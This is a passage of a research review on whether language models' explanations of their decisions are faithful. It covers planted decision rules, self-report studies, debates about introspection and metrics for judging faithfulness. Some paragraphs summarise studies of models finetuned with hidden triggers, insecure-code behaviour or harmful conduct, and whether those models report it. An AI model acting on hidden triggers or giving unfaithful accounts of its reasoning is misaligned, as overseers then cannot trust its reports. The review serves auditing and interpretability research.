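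More than 45 of the attempts failed, including those that used autoencoder features, attention weights and probing classifiers. The agent explored these three methods for four and a half hours after the researchers encouraged it to look for ground-breaking ideas, and all of them made the predictions worse. Zhong and colleagues conclude that larger gains may require substantially new methods.

That conclusion is plausible, but a single search is limited evidence for it. The agent began with gradients and explanations, and most of its successful changes improved how GPT-5.1 used them. A method that needed a different kind of investigator might have performed poorly here. The list of candidate rules also relies on some knowledge of what the planted rules look like, so part of the gain might not carry over to a model with a different kind of rule.

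### How much the verdicts reveal without internal access

Tree voting's results are the strongest reason to doubt how much the white-box methods add. It uses only the ten cases and their verdicts, yet it scored 78.5% in the unfaithful condition, compared with 78.7% for RelP. It also scored slightly higher than plain gradients in both the faithful and unfaithful conditions.

Tree voting has an unfair advantage over GPT-5.1, which has to consider any rule that it can put into words. Tree voting assumes a shallow decision tree and takes its possible cut-offs from values in the test cases. An auditor who knew this much about a model's hidden rule would already have solved a large part of the problem, so this result doesn't mean that they could replace RelP with tree voting.

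Tree voting also has the advantage of combining the votes of many trees that fit the evidence, while GPT-5.1 must use a single rule. If two rules fit the ten cases equally well, GPT-5.1 may choose the wrong one and make the same mistake on many new cases. This could account for some of the difference between tree voting and GPT-5.1 with the ten cases alone, even though both use the same evidence.

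RelP still led tree voting in the other two conditions, by 2.6 points without explanations and 3.1 points with faithful ones. Its field F1 was higher in all three conditions, by 4.9 to 10.4 points. So RelP probably provides information that the verdicts don't. However, its lead over the best available use of the verdicts is smaller than its lead over GPT-5.1 with the ten cases alone, and the headline result of "3–5 percentage points" covers only the lead over GPT-5.1.

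A more direct test would give the RelP scores to the tree-voting program, for example by giving more weight to trees that use high-scoring fields. If accuracy rose well above 79%, the scores would contain information that the ten verdicts lack. Zhong and colleagues do not report such a test.

### How far the results reach

All 720 models are versions of one two-billion-weight model, which is small by current standards. A larger model might describe its rule better without training, which would favour prefill, or it might carry out the rule in a way that is harder to detect from gradients. The benchmark can't show which is more likely. Zhong and colleagues list testing larger models and more varied decisions as the next steps.

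The rules are also artificial. The researchers generated them at random, using only fields that the input names, so knowing how people usually choose cars doesn't help an investigator. A real model's decision rules would often be less tidy but easier to guess. Naming every field in the input also gives gradient-based methods an advantage.

The fixed set of cases probably favours the white-box methods. RelP's lead shrinks as the number of cases grows, and it would presumably also shrink if the investigator could choose or edit its cases.

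Later work complicates the negative results for the other tools. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the models with a method that did less damage to their general abilities, and reran nine of the investigators on both versions. They describe in detail one depth-3 model whose rule used brand, number of seats and price. When GPT-5.1 used the logit lens on the original model, it proposed a rule about price alone in four of five runs, and that rule predicted about 56% of the verdicts. On the retrained model, it proposed rules with both brand and price in four of five runs, and these predicted 74% to 77%.

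GPT-5.1 was given the same ten cases and verdicts for both versions, so the improvement came from the lens or from chance. The lens output had changed in a way that fits the better rules. For the six BMWs that the model rejected, brand names appeared 13 times among the ten highest-scoring tokens at each layer before retraining and 64 times afterwards. For the two BMWs that it accepted, brand names disappeared from the output. This example shows that a poor result in Pando can depend on how the researchers trained the model. Wang and colleagues chose the model as an illustration, so the result may not generalize to the logit lens on other well-trained models.

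Another possible explanation for the negative results is that GPT-5.1 was not capable enough to use the tools. Karvonen and colleagues used newer models as investigators, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, to predict how edits to a prompt would change the behaviour of ordinary models with no planted rule. Sparse autoencoders and two other tools that describe activations in words did not improve on predictions made by reading the conversation. So using a more capable investigator did not make these tools useful, at least on that task. Karvonen and colleagues did not test gradient methods, so it is still unknown whether Pando's positive result extends to ordinary models.

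## Can models report preferences planted by finetuning?

Pando sets how faithful the explanations are. Other researchers plant only the behaviour, ask the model how it decides, and measure how faithful its answer is by comparing it with what they planted. Pando's no-explanation models mostly gave poor reasons, but some larger models have done better.

### An early attempt with simple text rules

*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) introduces ArticulateRules, a dataset built from 29 types of simple rule. Each input is a string of five words or numbers. A rule might be that the string contains the word "lizard", or that it contains a digit. In the classification task, a model is given some labelled strings and labels a new one true or false. In the articulation task, it is given labelled strings and must either state the rule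 in its own words or choose it from two options.

A model can label strings correctly while following a slightly different rule from the intended one. If "dog" appears only in lower case, for example, the labels can't show whether "DOG" would count. Sherburn and colleagues therefore tested the models on 15 kinds of altered input, including misspellings and changes of case.

After finetuning on 300 ordinary examples and then on 500 altered ones, GPT-3 labelled more than 90% of both ordinary and altered strings correctly for ten of the rules. When asked to state these rules in its own words, it got none of them right. It was then trained on correct explanations of nine rules and tested on the tenth, with each rule held out in turn. Its accuracy rose above zero for only three rules, and above 15% for only one. It did better when given two options to choose from, scoring above 50% on six rules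 before the training on explanations and on nine after it.

The experiment doesn't establish why GPT-3 failed. Sherburn and colleagues point out that the explanation training used only ten rules, so it had little variety. The model's general ability probably mattered too. Without finetuning, GPT-4 stated 72% of rules correctly and GPT-3 stated 7%, averaged over the three types of rule that each model applied best.

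Stating the rule is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. The prompt in the articulation task contains dozens of labelled strings, so a model could work out the rule from them without using any information about itself. GPT-4's success may therefore show only that it is good at spotting patterns. GPT-3's failure is all the more striking because the evidence for the right answer was in the prompt.

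### Predicting an answer and describing a tendency

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) removed this kind of evidence from the prompt. They asked models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical questions, such as whether the answer would be an even number or what its second character would be. The models had to reply without first writing out their reasoning. After GPT-4o was finetuned on 30,000 such questions, its accuracy on new datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

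"Looking Inward" tested whether a model has information about itself that an outsider lacks by training both the model and a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted them, although GPT-4o was generally the stronger model. When further finetuning changed a model's behaviour, its predictions about itself followed the new behaviour.

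However, a model could pass these tests by self-simulation, which means working out its answer internally and then reporting the property it was asked about. Binder and colleagues consider this a natural explanation of their results. Self-simulation doesn't tell a model why it would give that answer. The car adviser could use it to predict that it would say yes to a certain car, without being able to say that the car's condition was the reason.

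Later work also suggests that predicting single answers is a separate ability from knowing one's general tendencies. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) repeated the training on four newer models. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on new kinds of question rose from 45.8% to 73.6%. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 43.2%. The researchers also asked the model how often it does things such as giving up a correct answer when a user objects. The correlation between these estimates and its actual behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

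Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, came closer to the reasons behind a decision. They finetuned models on examples of risk-seeking or risk-averse behaviour, and the models could then report which tendency they had (described in *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025). No training example described the tendency in words. Models that had learned to write insecure code made similar reports, such as "The code I write is insecure" (quoted in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, 2025).

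These reports describe the model's behaviour in general, which the model would not learn by simulating its answer to one question. But "risk-seeking" is a broad label that reveals little about how a model weighs one consideration against another. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) also describes models' ability to report what they have learned as unreliable without training, and presents a method for training it.

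### Random preferences for 100 characters

Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models could report a planted preference in numerical detail. They invented 100 choosers, mostly by giving a familiar character something to shop for. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos, and Jason Bourne between central vacuum systems. A character's options always differ on the same five attributes, and each attribute has a random weight between −100 and 100. A positive weight means the character wants more of that attribute.

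The character picks the option with the higher weighted sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here w is the weight of an attribute and x is its value for that option, rescaled so that every attribute covers the same range. The attributes below are Jason Bourne's, but the weights and values are invented for illustration.

| Attribute | Weight | Value in A | Value in B | Points for A | Points for B |
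|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suction power | −40 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −8 | −32 |
| Noise | 20 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 12 | 10 |
| Dirt capacity | 70 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 56 | 28 |
| Hose reach | −100 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −70 | −20 |
| Filtration | 10 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 7 | 5 |
| Total | | | | −3 | −9 |

Bourne chooses A. He dislikes its long hose, but its weaker suction and larger dirt container outweigh that for him. These preferences are unusual. The weights are random so that a model can't guess them from what people usually want.

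Plunkett and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, or 5,000 in all. The examples contained the two options and the character's choice, but never the weights. They then compared three sets of weights:

- The target weights are the random numbers that generated the training choices.
- The learned weights are the ones the finetuned model actually uses. Plunkett and colleagues estimated them from 50 new choices per character, using logistic regression, a statistical method that finds the weights that best account for a series of yes-or-no outcomes.
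- The reported weights are the model's own account. The model received a new pair of options and had to state how heavily it weighed each attribute, from −100 to 100, without giving its choice. The researchers averaged ten such reports for each character.

The learned weights correlated with the target weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training worked well but imperfectly. (A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they are unrelated.) A faithful report should match the learned weights, because these determine the model's choices. If the model never fully learned Bourne's dislike of long hoses, reporting the target weight would misdescribe how the model chooses.

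Where finetuning didn't fully instill the target weights, the model probably kept some ordinary preferences, and it could report these correctly by guessing from common sense. So Plunkett and colleagues asked the original models, which had never seen the characters' choices, the same questions and compared their answers with the finetuned models' learned weights. If common sense were enough, the original models would do well too.

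| Whose reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.10 (0.02 to 0.19) | −0.01 (−0.09 to 0.08) |
| Finetuned on the choices | 0.54 (0.47 to 0.62) | 0.50 (0.42 to 0.59) |
| Also trained on accurate reports | 0.74 (0.68 to 0.80) | 0.75 (0.69 to 0.81) |

Each figure is the correlation between reported and learned weights, with a 95% interval. The original models' guesses barely correlated with the learned weights, so the finetuned models must have used something they learned from the choices. They couldn't have inferred the weights by looking back at those choices, because each report came from a separate conversation.

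A correlation of 0.54 still leaves a lot of error. One way to judge it is to ask how often a reader who applied the reported weights would predict the model's choice. If the differences between options follow roughly a bell curve, two sets of weights with correlation r pick the same option with a probability of about:

1 − arccos(r) ÷ π

This gives 68% for a correlation of 0.54 and 77% for 0.75, compared with 50% for guessing. These are rough estimates, and they aren't comparable with the accuracies in Pando, which uses different kinds of rules. They suggest that the untrained reports are informative but not a reliable guide to any one decision.

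### Training on accurate reports

The last row of the table comes from a second experiment, in which Plunkett and colleagues finetuned the models again on correct reports for 50 of the characters. They tested the models on the other 50 characters, then swapped the two groups and averaged the results. Since the weights are random, a model couldn't infer Bourne's weights from Macbeth's. The training must have improved its reports in some more general way.

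Plunkett and colleagues used the target weights as the correct reports in this training, although the learned weights would have been more accurate. They wanted to rule out the possibility that the models were only learning to report how they deviated from their targets, since those deviations probably reflect common sense. For comparison, they cite 0.80 as the highest correlation found between people's reported and actual weights.

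A third experiment used 100 new characters whose choices the models had not been trained on, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal. The models chose based on their existing assumptions about what each character would like. Training on reports about the original 100 characters raised the correlation between reported and actual weights from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o, and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

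Plunkett and colleagues take this to mean that the training also improved the models' explanations of their ordinary decisions. The result is promising but harder to interpret than the earlier ones, because the weights are no longer random. A model with a good sense of what people want in a cereal could report sensible weights without any information about how it chooses. The experiment has no equivalent of the original-model control, so the training may instead have made the models better at expressing common sense as numbers.

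Blandfort and Pawar's results show why this control matters. They asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour on sets of test questions. Each model's predictions correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour, so most of the predictions' accuracy came from how AI models behave in general. If a different model could guess GPT-4o's cereal preferences equally well, GPT-4o could make its reports without self-knowledge.

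### Access to the decision or a learned self-description

The random weights rule out common sense as the source of a finetuned model's accurate reports, but they don't show how the model produces them. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training a model to choose short hoses for Bourne may separately have taught it to say that Bourne dislikes long ones.

Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, gave this problem its name. They compare two causal chains:

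- With access, finetuning changes the preference, and the preference produces the report.
- With causal bypassing, finetuning changes the preference and also changes the report directly.

Both chains lead to accurate reports. Betley and colleagues had raised the same possibility about their own results, calling it "two different effects of the same training data".

The difference matters outside the tested cases. A report that depends on the preference should change whenever the preference does, but a stored self-description could stay the same and become false, for example if an unusual situation led the model to decide differently. Morris and Plunkett argue that stored descriptions are likely to fail in new situations because no training can supply one for every case.

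Because the experiment uses characters, it is quite plausible that the model's reports come from a stored description. A model might learn that Bourne dislikes long hoses as a fact about Bourne, much as it learns that Macbeth killed a king. It could then use this fact both to choose for Bourne and to describe his tastes. The report would be true and would share a cause with the choice, but the model could produce it without inspecting any decision.

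Some studies have tracked whether models' self-reports change along with their behaviour. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) finetuned GPT-4.1 models on data that made them behave harmfully, and then on data that reversed the change. The models rated themselves as more harmful after the first step than before it or after the second. Their self-descriptions therefore changed along with their behaviour, but each round of training could have changed the two separately. A model that produces hostile text on many subjects may also produce it about itself.

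*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tracks a model as it learns to switch to French in response to a hidden trigger. The model's self-reports almost never mentioned this behaviour until the model had learned it, and then the rate rose above 50%. If the model were only repeating what it had seen in the training data, the mentions should have started earlier. The timing is weaker evidence against causal bypassing, because the same training could produce the behaviour and the reports separately but at the same time.

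*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) shows that finetuning with a rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible low-rank adapter, can make a model describe its new behaviour. Adding a single fixed vector to the model's activations reproduced the effect. A change this simple might alter what a model does and what it says about itself without connecting the two.

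### How much should introspection require?

Researchers also disagree about what would count as introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. A model's report must depend on internal states that the input doesn't reveal, which they call privileged access. It must also come from second-order computation, meaning that the model represents something about its own processing and doesn't just react to it. A smoke alarm fails the second condition because it reliably detects smoke but doesn't represent itself detecting it.

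They describe Plunkett and colleagues' study as the most carefully controlled positive result in this literature. They think it gives good evidence of privileged access but doesn't settle whether the model performs second-order computation, because it may be retrieving a stored fact. They add that the reports concern stable preferences, so they don't show that a model can observe the computation behind a single choice. Binder and colleagues' result also meets only the privileged-access condition, since self-simulation involves no second-order computation.

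*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets a different standard, under which a model introspects only if its reports are more reliable than anything an outsider could achieve with the same amount of computation. Plunkett and colleagues' models don't clearly meet this standard, because an outsider can estimate the weights by watching the model choose. The researchers estimated the learned weights this way, using 50 choices per character, whereas the reports took ten prompts. They didn't test how accurate their estimates would have been with only ten choices.

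Morris and Plunkett originally thought that experiments like Lindsey (2025) avoided causal bypassing, but after a reader objected, they amended their post to say that such experiments might not. Lindsey added the activation pattern for a concept, such as "all capitals", to a Claude model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The "all capitals" pattern has nothing to do with injections, so it seemed unlikely to produce a yes directly. The reader argued that the pattern might push the model towards text about the concept, and that saying yes is a natural way to begin such text.

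Singh and colleagues then ran a version of this experiment on openly available models. In an added condition, they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injected thought in this case too. Even when given a separate option for prompt manipulation, the models couldn't reliably tell it apart from a change to their activations. They may have been detecting only that something was unusual.

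Much of this dispute doesn't matter for the narrower question of faithfulness, because a stored description can still be faithful. The correlation of 0.54 measures how accurate the reports are, whatever mechanism produces them. The mechanism does matter when deciding whether to trust a report that nobody can check.

### Looking for a shared mechanism

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the preference experiment on Qwen3 models, whose internals they could examine. Plunkett worked on both studies, so this is not an independent replication. The models came in five sizes, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All of them learned the preferences, with correlations of about 0.9 between target and learned preference weights, but only the largest began to report them accurately. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters tended to report the opposite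 of how they behaved, and nobody has explained why.

Pando's no-explanation models, at about two billion weights, may also have been too small to describe their rules without training.

With better training settings, the largest Qwen3 model learned to choose well long before it learned to report.

| Stage of training | Learned and target weights | Reported and learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
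| Checkpoint 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model was trained only on choices throughout, so learning a preference evidently doesn't immediately produce an accurate description of it. This counts against the simplest version of the side-effect explanation, though a stored description might just take longer to form. Google's Gemma 4 models didn't show this delay. Accurate reports again appeared only at the larger of two sizes, but they developed alongside the choices when they developed at all.

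Written reasoning also helped. When Atkinson and colleagues let the Qwen3 model reason before reporting its preferences, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training, though the team ran this check only once. Early in training, the model may already have had the information but needed intermediate steps to use it, or it may have imagined some choices and inferred its preferences from them.

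Atkinson and colleagues removed the finetuned additions layer by layer to find out what had changed between the two checkpoints. The later checkpoint's choices and reports responded to the removal five to six layers earlier than the early checkpoint's, which suggests that the preferences had moved to earlier layers. The researchers propose that the model's existing mechanisms for putting information into words can use a preference only if it appears early enough.

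The researchers tested whether the location of finetuning matters on the Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights and 40 layers, which reported its preferences poorly after ordinary finetuning. When they finetuned only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became much more accurate. When they finetuned only later layers, the correlation between reports and behaviour was around zero or negative. This is fairly strong evidence that location matters, because the researchers deliberately varied which layers they finetuned.

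They also checked whether choosing and reporting use the same parts of a model. They trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on the choices of one new character. In each pair, the adapter added to the early checkpoint gave unfaithful reports, and the one added to the late checkpoint gave faithful reports. For each adapter, they used gradients to estimate how much every component contributed to the choices and to the reports, then measured how similar the two patterns were. The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful adapters and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones.

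The researchers found support for this by switching on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task, then testing it on the other task. Faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than unfaithful ones to recover the same share of their full effect.

This is the best evidence so far against the kind of causal bypassing in which finetuning changes the choices and the reports separately. However, every faithful adapter used the late checkpoint and every unfaithful one used the early checkpoint, so some other difference between the checkpoints could explain the result. Atkinson and colleagues also compared 100 characters within the early checkpoint, which avoids this problem, but the correlation between similarity and faithfulness there was only 0.20, with a 95% interval that barely excluded zero.

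One would also expect shared parts if the model used a stored fact about Bourne for both tasks. The reports would then depend on the same information as the choices, but Singh and colleagues' second condition would still not be met.

The similarity scores of the two groups overlap, so the method can't show whether an individual model is faithful. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the overlap may arise partly because some faithful models with low scores are "correct confabulators", whose reports are accurate but come from a mechanism unconnected with their choices. Comparing these models' reports with their behaviour would not reveal this.

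## Edited models as a test of faithfulness metrics

Pando and the preference experiments test an explanation by comparing it with something the researchers planted. With ordinary models, researchers must rely on faithfulness metrics such as the counterfactual test, which score an explanation without knowledge of the true reason for the answer. These metrics often disagree, and Parcalabescu and Frank doubt that they measure anything beyond self-consistency. To test a metric directly, researchers need pairs of explanations in which they already know which one is faithful.

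Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, make such pairs by knowledge editing, which changes particular facts in a model and is meant to leave the rest of its knowledge alone. They call their framework Causal Diagnosticity. In one example, they edit one copy of a model to treat Berlin as the capital of France, and another copy to treat London as the capital. Both copies should answer no to the question "Is Paris the capital of France?", but for different reasons.

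| Explanation | Berlin copy | London copy |
|---|---|---|
| "No, because Berlin is the capital of France." | faithful | unfaithful |
| "No, because London is the capital of France." | unfaithful | faithful |

The metric then scores both explanations on the same copy. On the Berlin copy, a good metric should give the Berlin explanation the higher score. Diagnosticity, a measure that Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022 for other kinds of explanation, is the average result over N such pairs:

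D = (1/N) Σ dᵢ

Here dᵢ is 1 if the faithful explanation scores higher, 0.5 if the two scores are equal, and 0 if the unfaithful explanation scores higher. A perfect metric gets 1, and a metric that assigns scores at random gets about 0.5.

### Four tasks and two ways of editing

Zaman and Srivastava use four tasks, in which the two copies should always give the same answer.

| Task | Question | Explanation for one copy | Explanation for the other |
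|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Is Rihanna a singer? | Rihanna is a researcher | Rihanna is a lawyer |
| Analogy | Athens is to Greece like Paris is to Tonga or France? | Paris and Athens are capitals | Paris and Athens are cities in those countries |
| Object counting | How many of apple, dog and grape are fruit? | apple and grape | dog and grape |
| Multi-hop reasoning | Does Baldwin have more children than Eastwood? | Baldwin has 3 and Eastwood has 7 | Baldwin has 4 and Eastwood has 7 |

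In the analogy task, one copy of the model keeps Paris as the capital of France, while the other has Lyon as the capital and Paris as an ordinary city. The explanation about cities is true in both copies, so only the copy with Lyon as the capital can separate the two explanations.

In the main experiments, the researchers generate these explanations to fit the edited facts instead of having the models write them, because a model might explain its answer without mentioning the edited fact.

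Most of the edits use in-context editing, which puts a line such as "New Fact: dog is animal" in the prompt and tells the model to use it. The weights stay the same, so the two "copies" are one model with two prompts. The alternative is MEMIT, which finds the feed-forward layers that appear to store a fact and changes their weights. MEMIT can edit thousands of facts at once, but each one has to fit a fixed template of subject, relation and object, so it can't be used for the multi-hop task.

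### The metrics

Simulatability measures whether an explanation helps another model, the simulator, predict the answer. Zaman and Srivastava use a small Llama model as the simulator. An explanation scores 1 if it turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if it makes no difference.

Four other metrics come from Lanham and colleagues. They place the explanation before the answer, as written reasoning, and then corrupt it:

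- Early answering keeps only the first third of the text.
- Filler tokens replaces every character with three dots.
- Adding mistakes has a helper model swap a word for its opposite.
- Paraphrasing has the helper model reword the text.

The original versions give a yes-or-no result. The reasoning counts as unfaithful if the answer stays the same after any of the first three corruptions, or if it changes after paraphrasing, since rewording should not matter. Zaman and Srivastava use a continuous score instead. If z is the probability of the model's preferred answer before the corruption and z′ is its probability afterwards, the score is z − z′ for the first three and 1 − (z − z′) for paraphrasing.

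For example, one model was given the statement that the baseball player Satchel Paige plays hurling. With an explanation that repeated this claim, it assigned a probability of 0.96 to the answer that he doesn't play baseball. When early answering cut the explanation to "Satchel Paige profess", the probability fell to 0.05, so the score was the difference, 0.91. In an object-counting example, replacing the explanation with dots raised the probability of the preferred answer from 0.85 to 0.95, so the score was slightly negative.

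The last metric, CC-SHAP, comes from Parcalabescu and Frank. It estimates how much each input token contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then measures how closely the two sets of contributions agree. It works for explanations written before or after the answer.

The counterfactual test is missing from the published results because it requires the model to write a new explanation each time the input changes, and Causal Diagnosticity can only score explanations that the researchers supply.

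The metrics also don't all measure the same property. The researchers label a pair according to whether each explanation describes the edited fact, which Siegel and colleagues would call explanatory faithfulness. The corruption metrics test whether the answer depends on the written text, which is needed for causal faithfulness. A true explanation might have no effect on an answer the model would have given anyway. A metric can therefore score low because it measures a different property, rather than because it measures its own property badly.

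### Results on two small models

The table shows diagnosticity for Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion weights, then for Gemma 2 with 9 billion.

| Metric | Fact-checking | Object counting | Multi-hop | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.828, 0.893 | 0.630, 0.843 | 0.682, 0.585 | 0.561, 0.810 |
| Early answering | 0.756, 0.838 | 0.566, 0.724 | 0.468, 0.435 | 0.534, 0.859 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.534, 0.427 | 0.614, 0.579 | 0.542, 0.402 | 0.590, 0.639 |
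| Paraphrasing | 0.556, 0.525 | 0.425, 0.385 | 0.448, 0.525 | 0.535, 0.430 |
| CC-SHAP, before the answer | 0.559, 0.598 | 0.539, 0.506 | 0.442, 0.488 | 0.318, 0.939 |
| CC-SHAP, after the answer | 0.554, 0.540 | 0.551, 0.466 | 0.438, 0.658 | 0.345, 0.898 |
| Simulatability | 0.501, 0.507 | 0.499, 0.500 | 0.502, 0.512 | 0.501, 0.501 |

The filler tokens metric did best overall and was the only one to score significantly above 0.5 on every task with both models. Paraphrasing rated the unfaithful explanation as more faithful over half the time in four of the eight measurements. On the analogy task alone, CC-SHAP scored 0.318 with one model and 0.939 with the other.

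The filler tokens metric was less consistent on larger models. Zaman and Srivastava tested four of the metrics on instruction-following versions of Qwen with 7, 32 and 72 billion weights. Filler tokens had the highest average of the four at every size, but its score on the analogy task fell from 0.934 to 0.358 and then 0.218 as model size increased. On multi-hop questions, it scored exactly 0.500 with the 32-billion model. No metric clearly beat 0.5 on all four tasks for either of the larger models. Zaman and Srivastava did not include early answering or CC-SHAP in this test.

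### Why yes-or-no metrics can't separate the pairs

Simulatability's scores are close to 0.5 because nearly every pair is a tie, which the design of the test makes almost inevitable. The simulator will predict that the model will answer no whether the explanation is that Rihanna is a researcher and not a singer or that she is a lawyer and not a singer. Both explanations support the same answer, so they can't differ much in how well they predict it. They would differ on a new question, such as whether Rihanna is a researcher. Studies that use simulatability on ordinary models, such as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, do test simulators on new questions, so this result is little evidence about them.

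The yes-or-no versions of the corruption metrics have a similar problem. On Qwen, the filler-token metric scored 0.500 on fact-checking in its yes-or-no version and 0.828 in its continuous version. A corruption often produces a tie by changing the answer for both explanations or for neither, but the probabilities can still move by different amounts.

In tables from an earlier version of their paper, Zaman and Srivastava report simulatability scores between 0.000 and 0.083 and counterfactual test scores of 0.000 or 0.001. The scores are probably this low because the older formula counted ties as failures, not because the metrics nearly always preferred the false explanation.

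The two versions together show how common ties are. Under the published formula,

D = 0.5 + (wins − losses) ÷ 2

On fact-checking with the 7-billion-parameter instruction-following model, simulatability scored 0.018 in the earlier version and 0.502 in the published one. If both figures come from the same runs, the faithful explanation won 1.8% of the comparisons, the unfaithful one won about 1.4%, and the other 97% were ties, so simulatability rarely distinguished between the two and did not favor unfaithful explanations.

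### What the filler test rewards

Zaman and Srivastava also tried replacing the whole explanation, whatever its length, with a single set of three dots. Filler tokens then did much better, reaching 0.948 on fact-checking with Qwen and 0.962 on analogies with Gemma. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the shorter replacement looks more natural to the model. A simpler explanation, which they don't mention, follows from the formula.

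With a single set of dots, the corrupted input is identical for both explanations. If the model prefers the same answer in both cases, z′ is the same too, and it cancels when the scores are compared:

(z_faithful − z′) − (z_unfaithful − z′) = z_faithful − z_unfaithful

The metric now gives the better score to whichever explanation makes the model more confident in its answer, regardless of the dots. This fits another of their results, that Qwen's score on fact-checking was 0.948 whether they used dots, stars, dashes, dollar signs or paragraph marks.

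Under in-context editing, the faithful explanation repeats a fact from the prompt and the unfaithful one contradicts it. Reading a contradiction could easily lower the model's confidence, which would give the metric a high score. But this effect wouldn't help detect the car adviser's false remark about a low price, which contradicts nothing in the input.

The definition of the corruption scores changed between the two versions of the paper, which supports this reading. An appendix to the earlier version uses the absolute size of the change in probability, while the published version also counts its direction. Here are the scores for the 72-billion-parameter model on object counting.

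| Metric | Absolute change | Signed change |
|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.084 | 0.903 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.473 | 0.711 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.936 | 0.137 |

The new treatment of ties can't explain this. Even if every failure under the old formula had been a tie, filler tokens would have risen only to 0.542. Counting the direction must have reversed most of the comparisons, which can happen only when the model is less confident with the unfaithful explanation than with the dots. If the runs were otherwise the same, this was true of at least 72% of the pairs. So filler tokens succeeded on this task mainly because the false explanation lowered the model's confidence, not because the model relied on the true one.

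Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that the choice has a large effect. They prefer the signed version because a rise in confidence after the corruption should not count as evidence of faithfulness. Their reason is reasonable, but a metric whose score can change from 0.084 to 0.903 with the convention needs much more justification before anyone relies on it.

The drop from 0.96 to 0.05 may also be partly due to the broken text itself, since a fragment such as "Satchel Paige profess" is unlike the model's normal input. When the researchers cut explanations at more sensible places, the gap between Qwen and Gemma narrowed on every task except analogies. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) proposes a metric based on activation patching, partly to avoid unnatural inputs.

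### Did the edits take hold?

The labels in Causal Diagnosticity are correct only if the edited fact determines the model's answer. If the edit doesn't determine the Berlin copy's answer, the Berlin explanation isn't faithful to that copy.

Zaman and Srivastava check whether the edits worked using perplexity, which is lower for text to which a model assigns higher probability. After a successful edit, the faithful explanation should have lower perplexity than the unfaithful one. This was true of nearly all pairs on fact-checking, a smaller share on multi-hop reasoning and object counting, and less than half on the analogy task. They think the analogy edits conflicted with facts too firmly encoded in the models, such as the names of capital cities. They call their in-context results for this task unreliable, including the most dramatic figures for CC-SHAP.

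Failed edits can hide a good metric. Suppose that a share q of the pairs have the right labels and the rest have them reversed. A metric with a true diagnosticity of D would then appear to score:

qD + (1 − q)(1 − D)

For a metric with a true score of 0.9, this gives 0.74 if 80% of the labels are right, 0.5 if half are right, and 0.42 if only 40% are. This calculation is simplified, since a failed edit may leave both explanations unfaithful. But it shows how failed edits, rather than a bad metric, could produce a score below 0.5 on the analogy task.

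Passing the perplexity check is weak evidence too. With in-context editing, the faithful explanation largely repeats a sentence from the prompt, and repeated text is easy to predict whether or not the model uses it to answer. The check can also fail even when the edit has worked, because "the capital of Japan is Tokyo" is still easy to predict for a model that now answers with a different capital.

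One published example includes an explanation that is labelled faithful but can't be. The question is whether The Hunger Games was P. G. Wodehouse's favourite book. The explanation is that he died before it came out, so the answer should be no, but the model's preferred answer is yes, with a probability of 0.59. Both models were least accurate on multi-hop questions and object counting, so this is unlikely to be the only wrong label.

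Changing the editing method gives a more direct test. The next table shows results for the filler tokens metric on Qwen with the original set-up, with MEMIT, and with in-context edits and explanations that the model wrote itself.

| Set-up | Fact-checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context edits, researchers' explanations | 0.828 | 0.561 | 0.630 | 0.682 |
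| MEMIT, researchers' explanations | 0.498 | 0.768 | 0.496 | not tested |
| In-context edits, model's explanations | 0.485 | 0.495 | 0.528 | 0.507 |

The perplexity check showed that MEMIT's edits were much less successful than in-context edits on fact-checking, so the fall to 0.498 on that task is unsurprising. On object counting, MEMIT's edits were more successful, but filler tokens still dropped to chance. This drop would be expected if the metric had been rewarding agreement with the prompt, since MEMIT puts nothing in the prompt. However, filler tokens scored 0.768 on analogies with MEMIT, so the metric can sometimes identify the faithful explanation without help from the prompt.

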